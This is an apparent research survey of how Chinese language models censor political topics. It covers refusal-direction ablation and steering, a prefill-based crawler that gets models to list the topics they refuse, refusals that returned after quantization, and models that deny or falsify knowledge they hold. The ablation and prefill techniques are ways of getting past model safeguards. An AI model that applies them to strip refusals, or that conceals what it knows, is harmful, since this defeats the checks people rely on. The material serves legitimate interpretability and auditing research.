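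Frank reports that ablating the political direction eliminated refusals in every model. This complicates the comparison because ablating the eight-topic direction in Qwen3-8B left about 13 refusals on the same 72 prompts, so Frank must be referring to a different direction or different settings. If he means the supposed Tiananmen direction, ablating it also eliminated refusals on other topics, which would support a shared mechanism. Testing both directions on both sets of prompts, at the same layers and strengths, would settle the matter.

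Frank's data therefore do not contradict the high cosines in Qwen3.5-9B. Frank does not report the cosine between the two directions. Qwen3-8B also sometimes refuses where Qwen3.5-9B gives the official line.

The probes suggest that some topics have more in common with the rest than others do. In Qwen3-8B, probes trained on the other topics reached 100% accuracy on Tiananmen and COVID prompts by layer 3. On Tibet prompts, accuracy was only 62.5% at layers 6 to 9 and later rose to 87.5%. On Xinjiang prompts, it never exceeded 87.5%. These differences are small, because each test had only eight prompts and a single error gives 87.5%.

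General and specific directions can also coexist. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, compared Qwen3-8B with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B without specifying topics in advance. A crosscoder is a network that learns a common dictionary of features from two models' activations on the same text, with a direction for each feature in each model. Jiralerspong and Bricken reserved part of the dictionary for features that only one of the models has.

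The part reserved for Qwen contained a broad feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party and several narrower features for particular pro-China narratives. A standard crosscoder trained on the same pair of models learned only the broad feature. Political censorship can therefore look general or topic-specific depending on how finely the method divides the activations.

In the examples, steering along the broad feature switched both censorship and agreement with the government's account on or off. A single direction can apparently influence several forms of censorship at once, which would make sense if it acts before the model chooses among them. The examples do not show how often steering works or whether a separate direction controls that choice.

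Directions from different models are harder to compare. When Frank applied Qwen3-8B's political direction to GLM-4, refusals went from five to four out of 48, and the cosine between the two models' directions was 0.004. Frank infers that the models represent political sensitivity independently. But separately trained models don't generally share coordinates, so even directions for the same concept would normally have a cosine near zero. Jiralerspong and Bricken learned a correspondence between the activations of Llama and Qwen, then used it to transfer a sycophancy direction from Llama to Qwen, where it had a similar effect. Nobody has reported the same test for a political direction.

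### Erasing political content

Yadav and colleagues reduced refusals in two chat models by using LEACE to erase political content from their activations, as would be expected if a model needs to recognize politics in order to refuse. LEACE makes the smallest average change to the activations that gives two groups of prompts the same mean, whereas ablation sets a component of the activations to zero.

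Yadav and colleagues also applied the same edit to LlamaGuard 3, a model that generates a safety verdict for each prompt. Before the edit, it classified 44% of the political prompts as unsafe. Afterward, it produced no usable verdict for any of them, which makes the fall in refusals harder to interpret.

LlamaGuard 3's collapse suggests that the edit can damage text generation more generally, because removing only political content should have left the model able to write a verdict, even a wrong one. The same damage may explain some of the lost refusals in the chat models. PromptGuard, a classifier that does not generate text, hardly changed, labeling 95.9% of the prompts malicious before the edit and 95.7% after. It may not rely on political content, or it may use a nonlinear representation of it that LEACE does not erase.

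### Adding a topic restriction

García-Ferrero and colleagues ran the opposite experiment, adding their direction to install a restriction. Refusals of world-politics questions rose from 25% to 72% before the model began widely refusing ordinary prompts. The sensitive prompts used to find the direction were about China, but the new restriction covered politics in general.

A simple calculation shows why such a restriction mainly affects political prompts up to a point, then spreads to ordinary ones. Suppose a model refuses whenever a prompt's component along a direction exceeds a threshold. The components of political and ordinary prompts follow equally wide bell curves, with the political curve centered two standard deviations higher. The model initially refuses 25% of political prompts, and the same amount is then added to every prompt's component.

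| Amount added (standard deviations) | Political prompts refused | Ordinary prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 0.4% |
| 0.67 | 50% | 2% |
| 1.26 | 72% | 8% |
| 3.00 | 99% | 63% |

The gap of two standard deviations is arbitrary, but the pattern resembles the one in the experiment. The political prompts with the weakest signal are the last to be refused, and a push strong enough to make the model refuse them also carries most ordinary prompts over the threshold. A stronger push moves both groups equally, so fixing this requires a direction that separates them better.

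García-Ferrero and colleagues suggest more carefully chosen data or a gate that turns steering on only for certain prompts. With d as a direction for recognizing the topic and τ as a threshold, a simple gate would be

h' = h + cv if h·d > τ, and h' = h otherwise

The gate separates recognition (d) from response (v), so ordinary prompts below the threshold stay unchanged however large c is. The restriction is only as narrow as the topic d represents. If d represented disputed sovereignty instead of Taiwan, questions about Kosovo would also trigger the gate.

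## Automated discovery of the topics a model was trained to refuse

A fixed set of prompts covers only the topics its author thought of, so it can miss an unexpected trigger such as Kosovo. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) defines the task of refusal discovery, which is to find, without a starting list, every topic that a model refuses to discuss.

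Most studies of censorship take their list of topics from an outside source. Qiu and colleagues, for example, took theirs from China Digital Times, an organization that archives articles censored in China. Such a list shows what the authorities suppress, but a developer may have trained a model to avoid more or fewer topics. Training can also extend refusals to topics the developer never chose.

Anyone planning an ablation needs to know which topics the model refuses, both to find the direction and to test the edit on prompts the model originally refused. Guessing them is risky, since Qwen3-8B consistently refused only one of the 15 political categories in *How Alignment Routes*.

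### How the crawler works

Rager and colleagues had noticed that DeepSeek-R1 could give a lot of information about topics it normally refused to discuss if they supplied the first words of its reasoning. Their method, the Iterated Prefill Crawler, uses the same technique to make a model list the topics it refuses. It then uses each topic it finds to look for others, much as a web crawler follows links.

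1. **Generation.** The crawler picks a term at random from its list, which at first contains only the phrase "a sensitive topic", and asks the model about it. It also supplies the opening words of the reply or the reasoning, so that the model continues with a list of things it avoids. The crawler keeps the first ten items, because longer lists tend to repeat themselves.
2. **Deduplication.** The crawler translates Chinese items into English and compares each item's embedding, a vector that represents its meaning, with those of the terms it already has. It discards near-duplicates.
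3. **Refusal test.** The model writes six requests for help with each new term and then receives them as ordinary prompts. If it refuses to write or to answer at least three of the six, the term counts as refused and joins the list for the next round.

The refusal test is necessary because the supplied words push the model to name something, so it may name restrictions it doesn't have. An earlier version of the test put each term into a fixed question asking for the model's opinion of it. This worked for subjects such as fraud, but missed refusals that depend on the kind of request, such as when a request is too incomplete to answer.

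Finally, a language model groups the terms into topics, and the model under study ranks the topics by repeatedly choosing the more sensitive of two. The ranking is based on these choices, so it may not match how often the model refuses each topic.

### A benchmark with known topics

Rager and colleagues first tested the crawler on Tulu-3-8B, whose developers published its safety training data, which cover 36 topics. According to the paper's abstract, the crawler found 31 of them within 1,000 prompts, but the paper's results by category add up to 30, which matches the reported recall of 0.83.

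The baseline for Tulu-3 was to ask the model, in various ways, what it refuses to discuss. This found 28 topics with fewer prompts than the crawler, which makes the model continue a list. The crawler did little better, adding only subjective questions and requests for kinds of output the model can't produce.

Both methods missed the same six topics, including questions with no known answer and requests for the model to describe a dream. Most of these are types of request rather than subjects, so a model may be unlikely to name them when it lists sensitive topics. Some of the misses may not be errors, because the benchmark assumes that Tulu-3 refuses everything it was trained to refuse, and a model can fail to learn a refusal. The benchmark also doesn't measure how many of the topics the crawler found were false positives.

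### Refusals in four larger models

Rager and colleagues then crawled four models whose developers had not published their safety training data. Two of them, DeepSeek-R1-70B and Perplexity's R1-1776-70B, are versions of Meta's Llama-3.3-70B with further training for reasoning. The results for R1-1776 in this table come from a compressed version.

| Topics | Claude Haiku 3.5 | Llama-3.3-70B | DeepSeek-R1-70B | R1-1776-70B, compressed |
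|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons, fraud, self-harm | Refused | Refused | Refused | Refused |
| Drug use, academic dishonesty | Answered | Answered | Refused | Answered |
| Taiwan, Tibet, human rights, China's political system | Answered | Answered | Refused | Refused |
| Protests, subversive content | Answered | Answered | Refused | Answered |

The models largely agreed on dangerous and illegal subjects and differed most on Chinese politics. DeepSeek-R1-70B refused all 12 politically sensitive categories in the study. Llama-3.3-70B, the model it was built from, answered questions on these subjects, so the refusals very likely came from DeepSeek's further training. Cyberey and Evans likewise found frequent censorship in smaller models distilled from R1, but Naseh and colleagues found almost none.

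According to Rager and colleagues, asking DeepSeek-R1-70B directly revealed many of the ordinary safety topics but not its political restrictions, although the same baseline succeeded on Tulu-3. One possible reason is that a question about political restrictions can itself trigger the restriction.

The crawl also provided data on thought suppression. Half of 300 responses from DeepSeek-R1-70B were refusals, and the model skipped its reasoning in 96% of those refusals. But refusals made up only 60% of the responses without reasoning, which implies that the model also skipped its reasoning in about 64% of the answers it gave. Some of the answers without reasoning were short and harmless, and others were long and followed the government's position.

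When Rager and colleagues forced the model to skip its reasoning on 100 harmless prompts, it refused only three, including a question about types of tea. They also compared the model's scores for "Sorry" and "Okay" as the first word of the answer. The difference between the scores was 3.43 times as large without reasoning, and they conclude that skipping it makes refusal more likely. The ratio alone can't show this, because if "Sorry" scored lower than "Okay" in both conditions, as one would expect on harmless prompts, a larger difference would make refusal less likely.

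### Censorship that returned after compression

To retrain R1, Perplexity identified about 300 censored subjects and collected 40,000 user prompts in several languages, according to The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1*. Perplexity's model page, *R1 1776*, describes a test on more than 1,000 examples, judged by both people and language models.

The 70-billion-parameter version seemed uncensored at its usual precision of 16 bits per weight. Rager and colleagues then tested it after quantization, which compresses a model by rounding each weight to one of a limited number of values. The model refused ten of the 12 political categories at 8 bits per weight, but none of those ten at 16 bits. When asked to explain Tiananmen Square, the 8-bit model skipped its reasoning and declined, as DeepSeek's model does.

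This affected the public because Perplexity's official service was running the 8-bit version. A company engineer confirmed that its earlier evaluation had used the uncompressed model. Perplexity had fixed the problem by April 8, 2025.

*Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) explains that quantization can undo retraining because it rounds the model's weights. Suppose quantization rounds weights to whole numbers and retraining adds 0.1 to each. A weight that goes from 3.2 to 3.3 still rounds to 3, so the change disappears. A weight that goes from 3.45 to 3.55 rounds to 4 instead of 3, so the change becomes ten times as large. If most weights round to the same values as before, the quantized model may behave much as it did before retraining.

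This may not fully explain the 8-bit result. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) studied models trained to forget certain information. Rounding their weights to 4 bits restored much of it, but at 8 bits the models behaved about as they did at full precision. *QUAIL* (2026) found that even at 8 bits, 99.19% of the weights in one such model rounded to the same values as before the unlearning. Both findings can hold if the few weights that round differently account for enough of the change, since each moves by a full rounding step. Rager and colleagues did not compare the weights of the two versions of R1-1776, so the cause remains uncertain.

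Rager and colleagues present the case as an example of what crawling can uncover, but it is better evidence for testing the version of a model that people will use. Almost any list of topics censored in China would include Tiananmen, so Perplexity's own test would probably have caught the problem if the company had run it on the 8-bit model. Permanently ablated models also need this testing because rounding can partly undo the ablation, as it did in one of the edited models Ko examined.

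### A fixed screen of 46 models

Fixed prompts are better for comparing models, because every model answers the same questions. Frank screened 46 models from 28 developers by asking each about politically sensitive Chinese subjects and about matched subjects elsewhere. Each model's score is its censorship rate on the Chinese subjects minus its rate on the others, in percentage points. Frank began with eight prompts of each kind and later used 32.

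| Model | Score with 8 prompts | Score with 32 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2 (Moonshot AI) | +88 | +9 |
| DeepSeek v3-0324 | +75 | −3 |
| MiniMax | +61 | 0 |
| ERNIE (Baidu) | −50 | +74 |

Frank attributes these reversals to noise, since one changed answer among eight moves a rate by 12.5 points, but noise alone is unlikely to explain changes this large. If both prompt sets were random samples from the same pool, a model with a true score near 9 would score 88 on eight prompts less than once in a hundred screens. The first eight prompts were probably unrepresentative, or something else changed between screens, such as the scoring or the hosted models.

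The larger screen produced usable results for 38 models. Four scored above 20: ERNIE and Qwen3-8B at 74, Amazon's Nova at 38, and a model from the Chinese company Meituan at 21. Another 29 were within ten points of zero, including the GPT, Claude and Gemini models Frank tested. The score for Qwen3-8B must include more than explicit refusals, because the same paper reports that the model refused only 12.5% of sensitive prompts in English and 25% in Chinese.

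### False positives and missed topics

The crawler uses six requests to judge each topic, fewer than the eight prompts that misled Frank. If refusals are independent, the chance of at least three in six depends on the share of requests about the topic that the model refuses, as follows.

| Share of requests the model refuses | Chance that the crawler counts the topic as refused |
|---|---|
| 10% | 2% |
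| 20% | 10% |
| 50% | 66% |
| 80% | 98% |

The test is reliable for topics that a model almost always or almost never refuses. For topics it refuses some of the time, the result depends heavily on chance, so a crawl that tests hundreds of terms will wrongly list some that the model usually answers. Before using the list to find a direction, a researcher should retest the topics with more prompts and with matched controls like Frank's.

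Models often refuse requests they can't understand, so a meaningless fragment can pass the refusal test and become a false positive. The terms from DeepSeek-R1-70B include sentence fragments and a complete refusal message.

Missed topics are harder to correct. On their project page, Rager and colleagues point out that the crawler finds only behavior the model can put into words, and a model may consistently refuse a topic without being able to name it. The results also depend on where the crawler inserts the supplied words. Of the five positions they compared on R1-1776, the best covered 16 of 17 categories but missed Chinese historical events. Their main crawl of the model did find Tiananmen, so combining several crawls would be safer than relying on one.

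*Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (Gondil, 2026) asked four models to predict whether they would refuse a request, then gave them the same request in a new conversation. Their predictions were 80% to 96% accurate overall, but only 56% to 79% accurate on requests that a model refused some of the time. Llama 3.1 405B predicted refusal too often, and its predictions were correct for only 69% of the requests it nearly always answered. The study's requests concerned subjects such as weapons and fraud, so accuracy on political topics could differ.

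A model can also recognize a question it would refuse more easily than it can write one. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 produced few usable examples when asked to write questions it would refuse. Generating questions from a few examples and then testing them worked much better, which supports the crawler's use of a separate refusal test.

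A crawler that looks for refusals will also miss topics on which a model gives slanted answers, as R1 usually did in Naseh and colleagues' study. Models can also treat topics differently in subtler ways, such as by adding warnings. In *Understanding Content Moderation in Large Language Models through Restricted Books* (2026), six models almost never refused to discuss restricted books, but they added warnings to 38–52% of their answers, compared with 29–39% for unrestricted books.

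Extending the crawler to these cases would require a judge that can recognize slant and evasion. Frank compared such judges with a human rater on 96 answers. Google's Gemini labeled 43 as evasive, and the rater agreed on only 14. Most of the other 29 were partly factual answers or generic filler. Some of the models Frank considered as judges also refused to assess answers on Chinese politics.

### Searching without asking the model for a list

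Later methods do not rely on a model to list its own restrictions. *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (Au, Kurmanji and colleagues, 2026) studied models that researchers had trained to refuse questions about particular people or companies. Its method combines candidate names with common question forms and concentrates on the combinations most likely to cause a refusal. It identified the restricted names in every case and reconstructed up to 95% of the restricted questions, with up to 99.7% fewer queries than an exhaustive search. But it can find only names that are among the candidates, so it again requires a list.

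In *Which Words a Model Fears*, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) searched a model's activations using a word list covering most of its vocabulary. To find a direction related to refusal, they added harm-related words and neutral counterparts to the same prompts and averaged the differences in activations just before the reply. They then added each of 71,583 words to 48 harmless prompts that Qwen3.5-4B tended to refuse, and measured how far each word shifted the activations along this direction.

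The shifts predicted the model's behavior. On new prompts, the ranking of 40 test words by shift had a correlation of 0.92 with their effect on refusals. In seven other models, each with its own direction and ranking, the correlation was between 0.54 and 0.96. Words from the scan reduced refusals, but none of the six classes of words that the researchers had expected to reduce refusals did so.

However, a word's rank depended on its context. "Bomb" ranked at the 97th percentile when the scan used prompts the model tended to refuse, but at the 70th when it used prompts the model readily answered. The direction also came from harm-related words, so the ranking may not measure political refusal well. A political version of the scan would need a direction derived from political prompts that the model refuses, and a crawler could supply the first such prompts.

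Jiralerspong and Bricken do not need a list or a direction in advance, because their crosscoder looks for features that one model has and another lacks. They found a political feature in Qwen3-8B, but Rager and colleagues' results had led them to expect it. Their second comparison, between OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and a DeepSeek model based on Qwen3-8B, again found a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party in the Chinese model. This comparison is better evidence of discovery because it also found a feature they had not anticipated, for copyright refusals in GPT-OSS-20B. Strengthening this feature made the model refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich, citing copyright.

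This approach can detect slant as well as refusal, since the political feature in Qwen3-8B influenced both. But most features that appeared in only one model did not reflect a meaningful difference in behavior, so the recommended method is to use the crosscoder to screen for candidates and then test each one by steering. The broad political feature appeared in all three training runs with the same settings, while the narrower pro-China features appeared in two.

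The choice of comparison model also limits what a crosscoder can find. If two Chinese models represented the same restriction in the same way, the crosscoder would tend to learn it as a shared feature, and a search for differences would miss it.

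## Suppressed knowledge and invented answers after ablation

After ablation, a model may stop refusing a question but still answer it wrongly. The model may have learned the correct answer but still suppress it, it may never have learned the answer, or the ablation may have disrupted the information needed to produce it. A wrong answer can read the same in all three cases, so researchers need other evidence to identify the cause.

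### Telling withheld knowledge from missing knowledge

| State of the fact | Unedited model, asked many times | Other methods of drawing out the fact |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld | Sometimes states it | Often succeed |
| Never learned | States it only by chance | Fail |
| Disrupted by the edit | Sometimes states it | Often succeed, if applied without the edit |

With political censorship, researchers have to infer what the model knows. They can avoid this uncertainty in experiments by implanting the knowledge themselves. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a fact while denying that they knew it. One model wrote replies suited to a female user but denied knowing the user's gender. Because the researchers had trained the fact into the model, they could be sure the denial was false.

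Occasional correct answers are the most direct evidence that a model knows a fact. Liu Xiaobo, for example, was detained in 2008 after working on Charter 08, a manifesto for democratic freedoms. A model that names Charter 08 as the reason in even a few answers must have learned about it. A correct answer to a yes-or-no question is much weaker evidence, because a model can guess it.

Repeated failure to answer a question doesn't prove that a model lacks the information. The forum post *The CCP accidentally made great model organisms* describes questioning Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 about a driver who killed 35 people in the Chinese city of Zhuhai in November 2024. The model repeatedly answered that no official notice had appeared about the man's fate, and the investigators concluded that it lacked the information. An automated investigator later got the same model to state that he had been executed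 in January 2025. In another conversation, Kimi K2 gave the wrong month for the attack and invented a slashing, so censorship and poor recall can occur together.

False answers also make the problem harder than refusals do. An investigator can keep asking a model that only refuses until it answers, but if the model also gives false answers, the investigator needs some way to recognize the true one.

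It is also hard to show that a model could never have learned a fact. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) tried to remove certain facts from a model's Persian training text. Deleting the sentences where the parts of a fact appeared together was not enough, so the main experiment deleted every mention of the subject. Chinese internet censorship may similarly leave enough traces of an event for a model to learn about it, especially if the training data include other languages.

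### What the base model knows

The base model is the network after pretraining and before post-training. It is a natural comparison because developers are thought to add most political restrictions in post-training. Sanchez (2026), in *Correcting Suppressed Log-Probabilities in Language Models with Post-Transformer Adapters*, tested Qwen3-8B-Base on 31 facts about sensitive Chinese topics. For each fact, Sanchez compared a true statement with several false ones:

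margin = log P(true statement) − log P(most probable false statement)

A positive margin means that the model gives the true statement a higher probability than any false alternative. The statement that China has detained large numbers of Uyghurs in Xinjiang had a margin of 6.92, meaning that it was about 1,000 times as probable as the most probable false alternative. The margin was positive for 14 of the 31 facts, including eight of the nine that Sanchez classed as neutral but only one of the five classed as provocative.

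Sanchez concludes that the model knows the facts and suppresses them when the framing is more provocative. But the statements at different levels of provocation assert different facts. The neutral statement about Tiananmen is that the government used the army against protesters, while the provocative one is that China censors discussion of the massacre, so a model could know one and not the other. The margin also sums the log-probabilities of all tokens, which penalizes long or unusually worded statements.

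Suppression by post-training can't explain a base model's failures, because the model has not gone through post-training. It may not have learned the facts, or it may have learned the official account from its pretraining text. A clearly positive margin is therefore useful evidence that the model learned a fact, but a negative margin gives little indication of why it prefers a false statement.

### Measuring withheld facts in two Qwen3 models

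Casademunt and colleagues ran the largest comparison of methods for drawing out censored knowledge. They had GPT-5.2 write 80 questions on each of 12 topics, including Tiananmen, Falun Gong, Tibet and the Great Leap Forward. They asked Qwen3-32B each of the 960 questions five times, had GPT-4.1 grade the answers for accuracy, and kept the 100 questions with the lowest scores. They used 10 of these to tune the methods and 90 to test them.

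The researchers also built a list of facts that a good answer might contain. They had GPT-4.1-mini, an uncensored model of similar ability, answer each question 20 times. They then split its answers into single claims and kept those that appeared in at least three answers and that Google's Gemini 3 Flash judged correct. This gave more than 1,500 reference facts, about 17 per question.

The experiments used Qwen3-32B and the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, which also accepts images, and collected ten answers to each question. Gemini 3 Flash first checked whether each answer was a refusal that gave no information. It then scored the other answers for honesty from 0 to 100 and marked each reference fact as mentioned, missing or contradicted.

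The honesty score covers completeness as well as accuracy, so a vague but true answer scores poorly. The contradiction measure is the share of answers that conflict with at least one reference fact. Omissions don't count toward it, and an answer with one false claim counts the same as one with ten.

For ablation, the researchers used ready-made models with the harm-refusal direction already removed. For honesty fine-tuning, they trained the models on examples of honest behavior unrelated to China. For honesty steering, they added a direction found by contrasting instructions to be accurate with instructions to be inaccurate. The remaining methods changed how the question reached the model or what came before it in the conversation.

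| Model | Method | Honesty score | Reference facts mentioned | Answers with a contradicted fact | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | None | 42.8 | 44.9% | 36.6% | 6.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | Ablation | 55.2 | 61.2% | 23.4% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | Honesty steering | 59.5 | 61.8% | 24.8% | 2.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | Honesty fine-tuning | 52.0 | 55.4% | 32.9% | 4.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | None | 17.2 | 14.1% | 45.4% | 17.6% |
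| Qwen3-VL-8B | Ablation | 26.1 | 24.5% | 57.8% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Honesty steering | 25.9 | 23.0% | 46.4% | 9.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Honesty fine-tuning | 40.2 | 52.3% | 37.0% | 0.9% |

GPT-4.1-mini scored 94.0 for honesty and contradicted a reference fact in 3.9% of its answers, but the reference facts came from its own earlier answers.

In Qwen3-32B, ablation improved all four measures. In the smaller model, it almost eliminated refusals and raised the honesty score, but the share of answers with a contradicted fact also rose, from 45.4% to 57.8%. Most of this rise probably comes from the lost refusals, since a refusal can't contain a contradicted fact. If the percentages cover all responses, then excluding refusals, the share was about 55% before ablation (45.4 out of 82.4) and about 58% after (57.8 out of 99.4).

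The same calculation gives a different result for Qwen3-32B, where the share of actual answers with a contradiction fell from about 39% to 24%. The unedited model rarely refused, so the edit must have improved many answers that were not refusals. Casademunt and colleagues suggest that removing the harm-refusal direction could make a model treat every question as harmless. This might affect whether it gives a false answer as well as whether it refuses.

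Some of the improvement could also come from the light fine-tuning that these ready-made models received after ablation. In the same study, training on ordinary chat data unrelated to honesty or China made the models more truthful. Testing an ablated model that had no fine-tuning afterward would show how much of the improvement comes from the ablation.

### Facts that ablation did not bring out

Casademunt and colleagues also combined the ten answers to each question, giving a model credit for a fact if its answers mentioned the fact more often than they contradicted it.

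| Method | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.8% | 26.5% |
| Ablation | 85.7% | 42.5% |
| Honesty steering | 84.9% | 39.5% |
| Honesty fine-tuning | 77.3% | 73.2% |

Without any intervention, Qwen3-32B gave more than two thirds of the reference facts, so it clearly knew much of what it often left out or denied. The smaller model gave far fewer, even after ablation. After honesty fine-tuning, however, it gave 73.2% of the facts. The training examples contained nothing about the sensitive topics, so the model must already have learned most of these facts. At least 30% of the reference facts appeared in the fine-tuned model's answers but not in the ablated model's. Someone who relied on ablation alone would have wrongly concluded that the model didn't know many of them.

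The fine-tuned model still missed about a quarter of the facts. It may never have learned them, or it may still suppress them. None of the methods eliminated false answers, so the results set a lower limit on what each model has learned.

The models could also often recognize their own false answers. When the researchers showed Qwen3-32B its own answers and told it that another model had written them, it flagged 81% of the untruthful ones and 8% of the truthful ones. The smaller model flagged 96% and 29%, respectively. This suggests that the models had information that contradicted their answers, though they might have recognized only the style of official statements.

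A similar gap between what a model knows and what it says can appear outside politics. The forum post *What abliteration actually costs and why KL won't tell you* reports that carefully removing refusal left a model's internal knowledge of the truth intact, but raised false statements by 12 points when the model wrote its own answers. The change was a few points when the model chose between given answers. A multiple-choice test such as the one Arditi and colleagues used may therefore understate how much ablation affects what a model says.

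### Why the questions favored other methods

The way Casademunt and colleagues chose their questions put ablation at a disadvantage. The grader gave 0 to a false answer, 50 to a refusal and 100 to a correct answer, and they chose the questions with the lowest averages. A question that Qwen3-32B always refused would average 50, while one with three false answers and two correct ones would average 40 and so was more likely to be chosen.

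This made sense for a study of false answers, but it left ablation few refusals to remove. The researchers expect, but did not test, that ablation would easily outperform the other methods on questions a model always refuses, and would largely end the censorship there. This is plausible for Qwen3-32B, whose answers became more accurate after ablation, but less so for the smaller model, because more than half of its answers still contained a contradiction once the refusals were gone.

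### Accuracy in three other models

Frank makes the stronger claim that removing the political direction restores accurate answers in most models. The evidence comes from GLM-4, DeepSeek-R1 (7B) and Phi-4-mini. A human rater classified 32 answers from these models without ablation, 32 with the political direction ablated and 32 with the harm-refusal direction ablated. The answer counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

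| Condition | Accurate | Partly factual | Evasive | Invented or empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ablation | 15 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| Political direction ablated | 17 | 7 | 4 | 4 |
| Harm direction ablated | 14 | 11 | 5 | 2 |

Accurate answers rose from 46.9% to 53.1%, a difference of two answers, which is too small to distinguish from chance. A second rater agreed well with the first on which answers were accurate (an agreement score of 0.88), but at that score they would still disagree on about two answers in every 32.

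Ablating the political direction raised the number of factual or partly factual answers from 20 to 24, and ablating the harm direction raised it to 25, so the improvement is also not specific to the political direction.

These models also had little censorship to remove. The three models gave 32 answers per condition, about 11 each, which is very few for a claim about how each model stores knowledge. The intervention did not noticeably reduce accuracy, and none of the answers named the wrong event, but these results are poor evidence that ablation restores facts a model had been withholding.

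### Invented answers in Qwen3-8B

Qwen3-8B did have substantial censorship to remove, but the same method failed on it. Only one of the 96 answers it gave with the political direction ablated was accurate. The model described Pearl Harbor when asked about Tiananmen, and Waterloo when asked about the Hundred Flowers campaign, in which Mao Zedong invited criticism in the 1950s and then punished the critics.

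| Answer | Political direction ablated | Harm direction ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong event | 39% | 0% |
| Right event, wrong date | 20% | 6% |
| Generic text that loses the topic | 14% | 2% |
| Garbled | 19% | 15% |
| Accurate | 1% | 0% |

Frank writes that 72% of the answers substituted a wrong event or date, but those two categories add up to only 59% in the table. The 72% almost certainly also includes the generic answers, which lost the topic without naming another event. The table's percentages for all three categories add up to 73% because of rounding, but they correspond to 37, 19 and 13 of the 96 answers, a total of 69, or 72%.

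Missing knowledge probably does not explain the Tiananmen answers. Sanchez found that Qwen3-8B-Base strongly preferred the true statement about the army's deployment in 1989 to the false alternatives, with a margin of 17.96. Frank's intervention leaves the model's weights unchanged, so any loss lasts only while the intervention is active.

### Entangled facts or excessive strength

Frank's explanation is that Qwen3-8B stores facts about censored events along the same direction as the signal that triggers censorship. Removing the signal would then also remove the information that Tiananmen is in China and that the protests took place in 1989. Ablating the harm direction produced garbled text almost as often but no wrong events, which seems to support this explanation.

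That comparison is uneven because equal strengths can change the activation by very different amounts. The intervention subtracts a multiple of whatever component is already present. Suppose a question about Tiananmen has a component of 6 along the political direction and 1 along the harm direction. At strength 8, intervening on the political direction changes the activation by 48, while intervening on the harm direction changes it by 8.

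The overlap with factual knowledge could also come from the prompts. Frank's sensitive and control prompts differ in subject, so the direction should contain information about the subject in any model. Matching the subjects might not fix this. *On the Failure of Topic-Matched Contrast Baselines in Multi-Directional Refusal Abliteration* (2026) reports that in a 2-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model, matched prompts yielded no working refusal direction, while removing a direction found with unmatched prompts ended refusals completely. The overlaps that Frank removed from the political direction beforehand did not include historical knowledge.

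The other explanation is that the intervention was too strong. Frank used strengths from 2 to 20, all of which reversed the component instead of removing it. If the component contrasts Chinese subjects with others, reversing it pushes the activations toward non-Chinese subjects, which could explain why the model answered with famous events from outside China. The model would still have the facts about Tiananmen, but its activations would indicate a question about something else.

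The same kind of intervention produced no wrong events in the three other models, which counts somewhat against this explanation. Frank attributes this difference to how the models organize knowledge. That follows only if the interventions disturbed the models by similar amounts, and the classification of answers does not separate them by strength. The 96 answers from Qwen3-8B combine several strengths, so the wrong events could have appeared at all of them or mainly at the higher ones.

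In *How Alignment Routes*, Frank tried a milder intervention on the same model, subtracting a fixed amount along a political direction. Automated judges labeled some of the resulting answers evasive and others factual. Frank calls these labels exploratory because human raters had checked only whether the model had refused. If the factual labels are right, reducing the political signal does not always remove the model's access to the facts.

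The evidence fits a combination of the two explanations. The direction very probably carries information about the subject, and the high strengths probably turned its removal into a push toward other subjects. Testing true ablation, at strength 1, would help to separate these effects, as would asking the model about Pearl Harbor, Waterloo and uncensored events in Chinese history under the same intervention. If the model confused only the Chinese events, the direction would carry information about China in general, but if it confused all of them, the intervention would be damaging recall more broadly.

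## Ideological slant that remains when refusals are removed

A model that stops refusing and still recognizes the event in the question can answer with the government's account of it. This slant is harder to define than refusal because a true statement can also be an official position. Yang and colleagues compare each answer with a list of facts they drew up beforehand and count it as slanted if its framing favors the government's account over those facts. An answer that is faithful to the facts does not count as slanted just because it agrees with the government, but one that promotes the official account does, even if it also contains accurate facts.

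In about 75% of the slanted answers, the model replaced a sensitive subject with a harmless one, for example by calling a detention facility a vocational training center. About half openly endorsed the government's position, and 15% deflected. Some answers did more than one of these.

### Two sources of slant

A model can learn slant in pretraining from text that repeats the official account and leaves out criticism, even if the developer never intended this. In post-training, a developer can also teach it approved answers to particular questions.

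Chinese rules affect both stages of training. Providers can pass the required safety test with approved answers as well as refusals, so they have a reason to train models to give approved answers. Ito and Takaguchi (2025) report in *Exporting Ideologies via AI?* that providers must also reject any source of training text that is more than 5% illegal or harmful, and leave out anything that China blocks, including Wikipedia. China Media Project's *Tokens of AI Bias* (2026) describes Qwen3 models as broadly trained to give positive information about China, as well as to refuse sensitive questions. Outputs alone cannot show which stage produced this tendency.

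Ablating a refusal direction should affect the two sources differently. An approved answer learned in post-training may depend on some of the same internal signals as a refusal, since both are trained responses to a sensitive topic, so ablation could weaken both. But if the choice to give the official line has its own direction, as one study of Qwen3.5-9B suggests, ablating refusal could leave it intact.

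If most of the text about Taiwan in a model's pretraining data calls it part of China, then calling it part of China is the model's most likely continuation. The model does not need to detect a sensitive topic and switch to a special response. Ablation removes one direction and adds no new information, so it should have little effect on slant that comes from pretraining.

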